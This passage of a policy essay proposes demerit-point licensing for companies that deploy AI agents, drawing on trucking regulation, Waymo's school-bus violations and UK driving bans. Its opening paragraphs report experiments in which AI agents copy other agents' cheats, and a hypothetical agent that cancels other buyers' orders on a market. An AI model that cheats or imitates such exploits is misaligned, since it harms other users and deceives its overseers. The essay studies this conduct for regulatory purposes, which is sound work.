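It is also uncertain whether agents would copy a stranger's agent as readily as a teammate's, but one result suggests that they might. In a test with agents working alone, an anonymous example of a cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Saying the example came from a teammate whose work had passed made no difference.

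Suppose the vending company's agent discovers it can get scarce stock from an online wholesale market by cancelling other buyers' orders. Agents from 20 other companies see this in the market's public order history and do the same. Each of those companies could have restricted its own agent, so each should get points for its own breach. Giving the vending company points for all 21 breaches would take it far past the threshold, mostly for the conduct of agents it didn't control.

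Giving the vending company extra points would make more sense if it knew about the trick and failed to warn anyone. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. But warnings worked badly once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

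The market's operator is partly responsible because its system accepted the cancellations. Rejecting them might not be enough. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The operator might therefore have to hide cheats as well as reject them. If it ran no agents of its own, a licence for deployers couldn't require this, so the regulator would need separate powers over markets where agents trade.

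## How should points be counted when one organisation runs many copies of an agent?

A driver can drive only one car at a time, so licensing authorities hardly adjust for exposure. New South Wales allows professional drivers just one extra point. Deployers differ far more, because one company may run a single copy of an agent and another fifty thousand:

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
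| Tasks per month | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Incidents per month | 10 | 5 |

If each incident adds one point and the threshold is 13, A reaches it in the second month and B in the third. A loses its licence first, although its agents are 50 times safer per task than B's. Suspending A could even do harm, because if all its customers moved to deployers as careless as B, the same million tasks would produce 500 incidents a month instead of 10.

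Real ticket totals grow with a fleet in the same way. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Its business in the city grew quickly over the same period, so these numbers can't show whether its cars now park better or worse.

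Dividing incidents by tasks would correct for an organisation's size. It would also remove most of the reason to split up a company, since five subsidiaries that share the same agent would have the same incident rate as the undivided company.

### How little one incident proves

Incident rates are unreliable for small deployers. A company with one incident in 1,000 tasks has an observed rate of 0.1%, twice B's, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The company could be much safer than B, or its rate could be eleven times as high. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a deployer with B's true rate has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without an incident.

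A regulator could deal with this by comparing each deployer with a benchmark and acting only when luck is an unlikely explanation. With a benchmark of one incident in 10,000 tasks, the three deployers would look like this after a month:

| | Incidents expected at the benchmark | Actual incidents | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 100 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| Deployer B | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
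| Small deployer | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

B's record justifies points after one month, but the small deployer's doesn't. If 10,000 deployers of that size all performed exactly at the benchmark, about 950 would have at least one incident in any month, and each would appear ten times worse than it was.

The drawback is that small, careless deployers would keep their licences for longer. A company with B's incident rate but only 1,000 tasks a month would need ten months to produce as much evidence as B does in one.

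### How US trucking adjusts for size

FMCSA, the US trucking regulator, has compared hauliers of very different sizes since 2010. Its Safety Measurement System scores each haulier in seven categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) gives this formula for unsafe driving:

score = weighted violations ÷ (average number of trucks × utilisation factor)

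Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10 and a time weight that falls as the violation ages, until it stops counting after 24 months. The utilisation factor gives credit to hauliers whose trucks cover a lot of miles.

If we ignore the time weights and the mileage, a haulier with 200 trucks and 40 violations of weight 5 scores (40 × 5) ÷ 200, or 1. A haulier with 10 trucks and six such violations scores (6 × 5) ÷ 10, or 3, which is three times as high despite far fewer violations.

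The system then groups hauliers that have had a similar number of inspections with violations, and ranks those in each group from 0 to 100, with 100 as the worst. This avoids comparing a firm that has had three bad inspections with one that has had three hundred, whose rate is much more certain. Hauliers also need a minimum number of bad inspections before the ranking can lead to any action. For unsafe driving, most hauliers become a priority at the 65th percentile, but bus companies become one at the 50th because their crashes tend to hurt more people.

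FMCSA uses different divisors for different categories. Inspectors find worn brakes and falsified driving hours during inspections, so in those categories it divides by the number of inspections. Otherwise, a haulier would look worse just because inspectors stopped it more often. Speeding is often the reason for the stop, so there FMCSA divides by the size of the fleet. A regulator of deployers could likewise divide breaches that auditors find in logs by the number of records they checked, and breaches that customers report by the number of tasks.

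The rankings do pick out more dangerous firms. In FMCSA's own 2014 test, hauliers with a priority alert in at least one category went on to have a 79% higher crash rate than active hauliers with none.

But FMCSA uses the system only to decide whom to warn, inspect or investigate. A ranking suits that purpose, because inspectors have limited time and should start with the worst. It would be a poor basis for suspending licences. A deployer could cross the threshold just because its competitors had improved, and some deployers would always rank near the bottom even if all of them were safe. Suspension would need a fixed benchmark, and nobody has the data to set one for AI agents yet. A regulator could use rankings to choose whom to audit in the first year or two, then use the audit findings to set the benchmark.

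Tasks are also much harder to count consistently than trucks. Restocking ten vending machines could count as one task or ten. A deployer could lower its incident rate by dividing its work into smaller tasks, or by having its agents book thousands of meeting rooms alongside a few risky payments. Counting something that outsiders can check, such as payments or customers served, would make this harder, as would comparing payment agents only with other payment agents. FMCSA similarly compares articulated lorries separately from smaller trucks.

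### A better formula that the regulator turned down

In 2017 a panel reviewed the system at the request of Congress and found it conceptually sound, but said several features of its implementation needed improvement (National Academies, *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017). The panel wanted FMCSA to use item response theory to develop a more principled statistical method within two years.

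Item response theory comes from exam marking. A statistical model uses all the students' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how able each student is, rather than relying on question values fixed in advance. National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) applies the same method to estimate each haulier's overall safety. Data on violations across all hauliers would then determine how much each violation reveals about safety, whereas FMCSA's severity weights depend partly on the judgement of enforcement experts.

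FMCSA rejected the model, as FCCR's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers* reports, and chose to simplify its existing method. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), FMCSA approved changes that would merge 959 violations into 116 groups, replace the ten severity weights with two, and emphasise recent violations more. They would also replace the groups of similar hauliers with percentiles that adjust in proportion to a firm's record. FMCSA estimates that the new method would flag 3% more hauliers, and that their crash rate would be 10% higher than that of the hauliers flagged under the old method.

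These changes were still not in force in June 2026, when FMCSA's manual described the old categories and weights. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* also listed the overhaul as pending.

FMCSA's preference for simplicity is easier to defend for a points licence than for choosing inspections. A deployer can add up its points from a published tariff and see how close it is to suspension, which makes it more careful. It couldn't easily do that with a statistical model whose weights changed every time other deployers' records did. The regulator could still use such a model internally to decide whom to audit.

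### One bad update and 5,000 double charges

Copies of an agent usually share a model and instructions, so they tend to fail together. One Friday evening, the vending company from the earlier examples installs a faulty update on all its machines. By Monday, its agent has charged 5,000 customers twice for a $3 purchase. The same weekend, another company's agent sends $2 million of a client's money to a fraudster.

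The regulator could count these breaches in three ways:

| Method | 5,000 double charges | One lost payment |
|---|---|---|
| By cause, at three points each | 3 points | 3 points |
| By victim, at three points each | 15,000 points | 3 points |
| By harm, at one point per $100,000 or part of it | 1 point | 20 points |

Counting by victim gives the strangest result, because the small overcharges bring 5,000 times as many points as the lost $2 million. Those points also give the vending company less reason to stop the fault than one might expect, because it passes a threshold of 13 points with the fifth customer, and the other 4,995 can only make its suspension longer.

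Counting by harm ranks the two cases sensibly, but the result depends heavily on luck, since the same careless update would have done less harm on a quiet weekend. It also requires the regulator to assign a value to harms such as an unfair job rejection.

Counting by cause most closely matches what the company did wrong, which was to release one update without testing it properly. FMCSA's system similarly counts each type of violation only once per inspection. FMCSA argues that finding a safety problem matters more than how many ways an inspector documented it. EU fisheries law has a comparable cap of 12 points per inspection.

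Shared causes also undermine the earlier statistics, which assume that incidents are independent. If all ten of deployer A's incidents came from one bad update, they are evidence of one mistake, and A's true rate is much less certain than if the incidents had separate causes.

One weakness of counting by cause is that once a fault has caused one incident, the deployer gets no more points if the same fault causes thousands more. The regulator could fix that by adding points for every week the fault continues after the deployer knows about it, or should have known.

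The other weakness is that lawyers can define a "cause" as broadly or as narrowly as they want. A deployer could blame all its incidents on "inadequate testing" and ask for a single set of points. A workable rule might be that incidents share a cause if the same specific repair would have prevented all of them. It would still be harder to establish an incident's cause than to identify its victims, for the same reasons that attribution is hard.

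### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo is the closest working example of one organisation that runs many copies of an agent, because its cars share their software. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to get out of the way.

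Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October, and the company corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. In December it declared a recall, which required no further work because the cars already had the new software.

Counting by citation gives 12 breaches, or 36 points at three points each, while counting by cause gives one breach and three points. If nothing more had happened, one breach would have been the fairer count.

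But Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases, some of them after the recall. One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB also notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

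A software correction might not have prevented that mistake. Under the repair rule, the mistake would count as a new cause, so a company whose cars kept breaking the same law for different reasons would get new points each time. That seems right, because the company is responsible for its remote staff as well as its software.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the correction was complete. The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

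The Austin total is 19 or 23, depending on the source, and Waymo's own report counted 12 citations, so the raw total is uncertain even in a case that two federal agencies are investigating. Cameras on Austin's school buses also record every car that passes illegally, which makes violations more likely to be detected there than in a city without such cameras.

The violation rate is even harder to determine. In October 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, and NHTSA used that figure to infer that other, unreported cases were likely. At that pace, they would have driven about 15 million miles between the first known case and the last of the 12 citations, or one citation per 1.3 million miles. But most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so a more useful rate would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, compared with the same rate for human drivers.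 A regulator of deployers would likewise need to count violations per task in which an agent could have done serious harm, because such tasks may be a very small share of its total.

### A ticket for a car with no driver

Until recently, police in California couldn't give a driverless car a traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice on to the department, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was dangerous.

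The notices carry no points and no set penalty. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) contrasts this with the fines and suspensions that human drivers face. The companies can't get demerit points, although the remote staff who work for them assisting driverless cars must have none on their own licences.

A company that fails to pass a notice on to the DMV risks its permit. But the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that a company hides. The number of notices the police have issued doesn't appear to be public.

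The DMV looks at whether the company has fixed the problem. It told reporters that it would investigate after each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company couldn't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies must now also report the miles they drive, so the state could calculate rates per mile, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

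In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways without counting incidents towards a threshold. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of the cars drove into the same closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in June it reported more than a dozen earlier cases to federal regulators. The DMV called the November incident part of a pattern that earlier corrections had failed to stop. It restricted Waymo's permit six days after the incident and wants proof that the cars can reliably handle roadworks before it lifts the ban.

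Under a points scheme, the DMV would have had to decide whether three cars in one closure counted as one breach or three. Without one, it could avoid that question, because the problem's return after a repair was what mattered. A points tariff for deployers could also be based on whether a problem comes back after a repair.

### A sample scale

The numbers in the illustrative scale below are invented, and no regulator has tested anything like them on deployers. The threshold is 13 points.

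| Type | Breach | Points | Expiry period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Late incident report | 2 | 2 years |
| Safeguards | Missing or incomplete logs | 3 | 2 years |
| Safeguards | No human approval for large payments | 4 | 2 years |
| Harm | Rate of isolated minor incidents clearly above the benchmark for a quarter | 4 | 1 year |
| Harm | One fault behind ten or more incidents, with total losses under $10,000 | 2 | 1 year |
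| Harm | One fault with total losses of $10,000 to $1 million | 4 | 1 year |
| Harm | One fault with total losses above $1 million | 8 | 1 year |
| Harm | Each full week that a known fault continues | 2 | 1 year |
| Harm | Same kind of breach after a reported repair | 6 | 1 year |
| Concealment | Hiding an incident or altering records | 13 | 3 years |
| Grave harm | A death or serious injury that proper precautions would have prevented | Immediate suspension | Not applicable |

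A missing safeguard would count once per inspection, whatever the deployer's size, because a safeguard such as requiring approval for large payments is either in place or not. Only the entry for isolated minor incidents would adjust for exposure. Deployers that reported a fault themselves would get fewer points for it. A deployer returning from suspension would keep half its points until they expired, so that it couldn't start again with a clean record.

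One proven cover-up is enough for suspension. California did much the same to the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

Grave harm leads to suspension however few points the organisation has, as extreme speeding does for drivers in New South Wales. In Singapore, a prosecution over one death has much the same effect.

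On this scale, deployer A gets no points for its ten minor incidents a month. B gets four points a quarter, so unless it improves, it reaches 16 after a year and loses its licence. The company that lost $2 million gets eight points.

The vending company gets four points for its double charges. If it ignored the complaints for three weeks, it would get six more, and if the fault came back after it had reported a repair, it would reach 16 points and lose its licence. If it had first tried the update on 2% of its machines, it would have got only two points, because about 100 customers would have lost a total of $300. Large deployers reach the higher bands more easily than small ones because a fault spreads to more copies. This gives them a good reason to release updates in stages, though it looks unfair.

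In Waymo's school bus cases, the scale gives two points for the original fault. It adds four for the two full weeks between 30 October, when the company decided to install the correction, and 17 November, when it finished. The first violation after the correction adds six. The total is 12, one point short of suspension, so another recurrence would pass the threshold. The scale defines recurrence by the kind of breach, not its cause, so it wouldn't matter that a human assistant was to blame in January.

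The scale handles near misses less well. The first 12 citations add only two points in total, although any of those cars could have hit a child. A regulator might set higher points for breaches of rules that protect lives, as speeding tariffs do, but it would first have to know which of an agent's breaches are most likely to lead to serious harm. FMCSA could use years of crash data to help set its weights for trucks. Any first tariff for AI agents would be mostly guesswork, and the regulator should expect to revise it.

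### Points that outlive the model

The faulty Waymo release was in wide use for only about two months. Many deployers change their agents' models every few months, so points can easily outlast the model whose behaviour led to them.

How much this matters depends on the expiry period. The table below is for a deployer that replaces its model every four months and averages four proven breaches a year, worth three points each. It doesn't cover what happens after a suspension.

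| Expiry period | Average share of unexpired points that come from the current model | Chance of having 13 points or more at any given time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 1% |
| 1 year | 17% | 37% |
| 2 years | 8% | 90% |
| 3 years | 6% | 99% |

Any single expiry period would cause at least one of two problems for this deployer. If points expired as quickly as its models changed, it would almost never reach the threshold. If they lasted three years, it would nearly always be over the threshold, but 94% of its points would come from models it no longer used.

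Old points are still useful if the breaches came from how the company works. A deployer that kept no logs for its last model will probably keep none for the next one unless somebody changes the procedure. The sample scale therefore keeps points for missing safeguards and concealment for two or three years, and points for harm for only one.

The school bus cases suggest that even points for harm should stay on the record when the software is replaced. Waymo replaced the faulty release in November 2025, but its cars were still passing school buses in January. If the replacement had cleared the record, the January violations would have counted as first offences.

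A new model should therefore count as a repair only if an outside auditor has tested it on the task that went wrong. If the model passed, the deployer could have its points for that fault removed early, which would reward it for replacing a bad model quickly. If the same kind of breach happened again, the old points could return along with the new ones.

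## Would a regulator suspend a deployer, and what do points add to fines and liability?

A British driver who collects 12 points within three years must lose her licence for at least six months, unless a court finds grounds for leniency. The usual plea is "exceptional hardship", such as losing a job or being unable to care for a disabled relative. By the best-known estimate, about one in five drivers who reached 12 points between 2011 and 2020 avoided a ban. A deployer with thousands of patients or customers could make a similar plea, so it might reach the points threshold and still keep its agents.

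### How many drivers keep their licences?

The estimate comes from Cycling UK's *Exceptional Hardship" loophole lets one in five drivers escape ban*. Cycling UK, a charity that wants to close the loophole, combined two official figures. From 2011 to 2020 there were 83,581 cases in which courts imposed no ban because of mitigating circumstances, or 8,358 a year. In England, courts banned an average of 35,569 drivers a year for reaching 12 points between 2017 and 2021. The share that escaped is then

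8,358 ÷ (8,358 + 35,569) = 19%

These figures cover different years and areas. The first figure counts cases, not drivers, and officials don't record hardship separately from other mitigating circumstances, according to the justice ministry's answer to a question in Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Driving*, 2021). The first figure also excludes drivers who got a shortened ban. Parallel Parliament's yearly totals of bans are incomplete for 2017 and 2021. Using only the three full years, the average rises to 37,364 bans and the share that escaped a ban falls to 18%. "About one in five" is therefore a reasonable rough estimate.

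*More than 4,000 drivers with 12 or more speeding points*, from the motoring organisation RAC, reports that 4,154 people held valid licences in March 2026 with at least 12 points for speeding alone. Of these, 117 had 20 or more, and one had 45. The count may include drivers who have already served a ban, because a ban can end before the points expire, as a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driving Licences* (2019) explains. The RAC nevertheless describes them all as having escaped a ban. Parallel Parliament's *Driving* (2026) gives a better count of drivers who avoided one. In February 2026, there were 10,822 drivers with 12 or more points, for any offence, whom no court had banned.

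Some of these decisions have been followed by deaths. Christopher Gard got 12 points in a year, all for using his phone at the wheel, and a court let him keep driving. Six weeks later he was texting at 65 mph when he hit and killed a cyclist, according to Cycling UK. After another death, magistrates told the victim's father that they do no formal risk assessment and see which offences are on a licence but not the details of each. A court will probably lean towards leniency if it hears a lot about a driver's job and very little about her driving.

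Money may also affect who is banned. In the consultation behind the Sentencing Council's *Changes to the Magistrates' Court Sentencing Guidelines and associated explanatory materials* (2020), several magistrates said that drivers without a lawyer were at a disadvantage, and that those who could afford a "clever" one would find a way to avoid a ban. Many magistrates wanted examples of what counts as exceptional hardship, but the council refused to give any because every case is different.

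### Could a hospital make the same plea?

The justice ministry's examples of hardship include effects on other people's jobs, health and safety. Most drivers would struggle to show such effects, but a hospital whose agents book appointments and order medicines could show them easily, as could a bank whose agents block fraudulent payments or an employer whose agents run the payroll. Suspension would do real harm, mostly to people who had nothing to do with the breaches.

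Regulators already hesitate in such cases. Spain avoided giving points to fishing vessels because of the social cost, and Singapore bans builders from hiring instead of shutting them down. In August 2023, Cruise's driverless taxis blocked emergency crews in San Francisco, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

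Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab firms, was bolder. It refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017 and again in November 2019, although Uber had about 45,000 drivers there. According to the judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), the problems behind the second refusal included a flaw in Uber's app that had let 24 people drive on other drivers' accounts, for 14,788 trips. Other drivers had carried passengers without valid insurance.

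But Uber never had to stop operating. It continued through its first appeal (Engadget) and its second (Fortune, 2020), and it won both.

Uber won its second appeal because it had become fit to hold a licence, not because losing it would cause hardship. The court had to judge Uber's fitness on the day of the hearing, ten months after TfL's decision. By then two consultancies had confirmed that Uber had repaired the weaknesses in how it tested and released software, and its regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The judge treated Uber's size as a source of greater risk that called for better systems. The court gave Uber an 18-month licence with conditions and ordered it to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

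TfL's pressure probably made Uber safer. The chair of Uber London's board accepted that a critical review TfL had commissioned sped up some improvements, though the company had begun its programme to cut breaches nine months before TfL refused it a licence. But other companies may conclude that they can wait for a refusal, fix problems during the appeal and keep their licences.

If reaching 13 points meant suspension, a court would have to decide only whether the breaches happened, so a deployer couldn't avoid suspension by fixing the problems afterwards. But Parliament allowed an exception to the equally clear threshold for British drivers, and a law on AI deployers would probably include one too.

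Legislators could weaken the plea by requiring each licence applicant to show how it would run essential services for three months without agents. The hospital would need trained staff or a contractor on standby, which would offset some of the savings from agents. It ought to have such a plan anyway, in case its AI supplier has a long outage.

### Narrower penalties

In April 2026 California gave its DMV milder options than suspension. The DMV can now limit a driverless fleet's size, speed, operating area and hours, restrict the weather it drives in, or require a person on board. A company can get a restriction lifted by sending data that show how it has dealt with the problem. Before the change, the DMV had taken action against only two driverless car companies. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from freeways six days after an incident, but let the cars keep driving on other roads. One case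 doesn't prove much, but a regulator will probably act sooner if it can do so without shutting down a whole service.

Suppose a hospital reaches 13 points mainly because the agent that orders its medicines keeps making payments that nobody approved. The regulator could choose among these penalties:

| Penalty | What changes at the hospital | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one class of task | Staff order medicines; agents still book appointments | Some medicines may arrive late |
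| Bar new deployments | No agents in departments that don't have them yet | Patients there wait longer for any improvement |
| Require human approval | A person checks every order before payment | Orders take longer, and staff have less time for patients |
| Probationary licence | Nothing, unless it gets two more points within a year | None at first, but suppliers and patients bear the risk of another breach |

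Evidence from drink-driving is a reason to be wary of partial penalties. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, an older American review, reports that offenders who went into treatment and kept a restricted licence had more accidents and violations than those with a full suspension. Much of the benefit of full suspension may come from less driving. But a drink-driver is dangerous on any trip, including the drive to work that a restricted licence allows. Stopping the hospital's agents from ordering medicines would remove most of the risk if all its breaches came from that task, but not if they came from careless supervision of every agent.

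A bar on new deployments is the weakest choice here, because the faulty ordering agent would carry on.

Human approval deals with the fault directly, but Reed and colleagues warn that people who check an AI system's suggestions may approve them without using their own judgement. Checking every task also gets expensive. At 30 seconds a check, a deployer whose agents complete a million tasks a month would need about 34 people working eight hours a day, every day, so it could afford to check only the riskiest tasks.

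A technical limit might prevent repeat breaches with less disruption than a suspension. The RAC wants courts to be able to order repeat speeders to fit a device that stops the car from exceeding the speed limit, except in emergencies, which the device logs. Similarly, the hospital's bank could reject any payment above a set sum that a manager hasn't approved. This would hardly affect patients, but it would work only for breaches that software can recognise.

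Uber's 15-month licence in 2018 was much like probation. According to Engadget, Uber had to send TfL a report every six months, have three non-executive directors on its board, and give a month's notice of major changes to the business. TfL later complained that Uber didn't recognise in its reports how serious some breaches were. Even so, probation looks like a good first penalty, since it harms outsiders the least and Denmark's conditional suspensions reduced offences in both the short and long run. It works only if the deployer believes that a real suspension comes next.

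### Notice, evidence and appeal

Before a company loses its licence, it should know what it has done wrong, see the evidence and be able to appeal to somebody independent. These steps take time, which a company can use to delay the penalty.

American drink-driving law shows how to keep the suspension process short. In 48 states, as of July 2020, a driver who failed or refused an alcohol test could lose her licence before any trial. The arresting officer usually takes the licence on the spot, according to NHTSA. The driver typically gets a temporary one, which gives her time to arrange other transport and ask for a hearing. NHTSA advises limiting the hearing to whether the officer had good grounds for the stop and the test, and whether the driver failed or refused it.

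*Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina, 2007) tested whether the speed of suspension matters by comparing laws that suspend licenses before conviction with laws that suspend them after, across 46 states. Suspension before conviction reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, saving an estimated 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had "virtually no effect", Wagenaar told Scientific American.

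Certainty may be part of the explanation, as well as speed. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that American courts often failed to impose the full suspension the law provided, so a driver whose case went to court faced a less certain penalty as well as a later one.

For a company that plans ahead, uncertainty about the outcome of an appeal would probably weaken the threat of losing its licence more than delay would. In the three-strikes example, losing the licence cost the deployer 10 million, and the threat worked if the regulator caught at least 2% of breaches at the last strike. A ten-month delay reduces that loss only slightly, to about 9.3 million in today's terms. If the deployer also has a 50% chance of winning its appeal, the expected loss falls to about 4.7 million, and the regulator has to catch at least 4.3% of those breaches. The deployer's profits from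 skipping the safeguard during the appeal would weaken the threat further.

Points have a procedural advantage here, because the regulator can settle the evidence one breach at a time. It could send the hospital a notice for each breach, with the supporting log entries, and allow 30 days for a challenge. By the time the total reached 13, only the last breach would still be open to dispute. California has a similar first step for driverless cars. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes notices that require a company to give the DMV information about traffic violations or risky behaviour, and the DMV can act against a company that doesn't answer.

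The regulator also needs a rule for what happens during an appeal. The law firm page Olliers' *Exceptional Hardship* says a driver in Britain can often get a ban put on hold until the appeal court hears the case. If every deployer could do that, even a hopeless appeal would be worthwhile because it would delay the suspension, but if none could, a company that later won its appeal would already have lost customers. As a compromise, the regulator could require human approval for the disputed tasks until the appeal is decided, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days for the decision. Repairs made in the meantime could shorten the suspension but not cancel it, which would avoid the result in Uber's case.

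Suspending a deployer on the spot would rarely be fair, because proving an agent's breach may depend on records from several companies, while a driver's breath test takes minutes. The power would make sense for ongoing dangers, such as an agent that is emptying customers' accounts.

### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

Governments, courts and insurers can already make companies pay for what their AI systems do. The table compares those tools with a points scheme:

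| Tool | Does it reach deployers? | Does it need proof of harm? | Do past breaches count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines under the EU's AI Act | Some of them | No | They may raise a fine, but no total triggers suspension |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if they deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Not for deception; unfairness needs actual or likely harm | Mainly if the company breaks an earlier order |
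| Civil liability | Yes | Yes | As evidence that the company knew of a risk |
| Insurance | Those that buy cover | Usually, since insurers pay out on losses | Yes, through higher premiums |
| Points | Yes, if they need a licence | No | Yes, until they expire |

EU regulators can already fine companies that don't disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content, according to Axios. But many agents won't count as high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so most of the AI Act's other duties won't cover them. The fines for the most powerful models apply to their developers. A vending company whose agent charged customers twice would probably face no fine under the Act.

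The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against that company, because its powers over unfair and deceptive practices cover most American businesses. Its 2026 inquiries, however, concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which are developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on such practices. It gets an order against the company, then seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. This resembles probation, but the FTC can take on only a few cases, so most deployers would never face an order.

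Civil liability compensates victims, which points can't do, and it ties the payment to the size of the loss. The company whose agent sent $2 million to a fraudster would expect a lawsuit, but hardly anyone would sue over a $3 double charge unless lawyers combined thousands of claims. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, so victims would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder while nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable. From December 2026, an EU directive makes it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software, but it mainly targets the software's makers rather than those who use it.

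Published rules for giving points could help courts judge whether a deployer was careful. If the rules gave three points for missing logs, a court would have some evidence that careful deployers keep them.

Insurance could work alongside both. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to inspect the agent and to charge careless deployers more. It could use points to set premiums before any claims arrive, as Quebec's public insurer did for drivers. On its own, insurance covers only harm that somebody notices and claims for. It can also weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits, because the insurer pays most of the damages. A deployer might also insure against income lost during a suspension, so a regulator would want to ban such policies.

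Points therefore overlap least with fines and liability when a breach has harmed nobody yet, or has harmed many people too slightly for any of them to sue. A lawsuit is more effective than points when a breach causes one large, obvious loss.

### What points would add

A public register of points would let a hospital check a contractor's record before giving it access to patients' data. Insurers and other regulators could use the register too. British magistrates' difficulties suggest that each entry should briefly describe what happened as well as give the number of points. But a company might have a clean record only because nobody had inspected it, and publicity would give deployers a reason to contest every point.

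Points can also give an early warning. A deployer that goes from two points to nine in a year has a problem, even if no single breach would justify a large fine or a lawsuit. The regulator could audit it then instead of waiting for a disaster. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer controls risk well when AI systems act autonomously, and that regulators need to become more active. That criticism also applies to points, since a deployer gets them only after a breach. It is weaker if most points are for missing safeguards, which an inspector can find before anyone gets hurt.

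The third attraction is that a rich company can't simply pay. A $1 million fine may not matter to a large bank, but the more the bank relied on agents, the more three months without them would hurt it. The British experience weakens this argument. Rich firms can pay for better lawyers, and the firms that rely most on agents would often have the most customers to cite when pleading hardship. A probationary licence or a ban on one class of task would be easier to impose on such firms, but would also hurt them less.

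### What points would cost

A regulator that gives points has to prove and record small breaches that it could ignore if it only issued fines, and it has to hear appeals. NHTSA says that states need six to twelve months to set up their suspension systems for drink-drivers and recruit hearing officers, although some have recovered the costs through fees on offenders. If, for illustration, 10,000 licensed deployers each had four proven breaches a year, and each breach took ten hours of staff time, the work would take 400,000 hours a year, or about 250 full-time staff. By comparison, the EU unit that oversees the most powerful models had 36 people in August. Automatic log checks would reduce the work, and so would licensing only agents that can do serious harm, such as those that move money.

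Another objection is that a points total looks more exact than it is. On the sample scale, Waymo's school bus violations added up to 12 points, one short of suspension. If the scale had set seven points instead of six for a fault that comes back after a repair, Waymo would have been suspended, and no evidence shows which number is right. A misjudged point would matter less if penalties rose in smaller steps, such as an audit at nine points, probation at 13 and suspension for one class of task at 17.

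The last drawback is that companies may treat the points below the threshold as an allowance. The deployer in the three-strikes example used up two strikes before it started to comply. Fining companies for every point would make the allowance less attractive but wouldn't remove it. If courts often accepted hardship pleas, the allowance would extend beyond the threshold, as it has for the British driver who still has a licence with 45 points for speeding.
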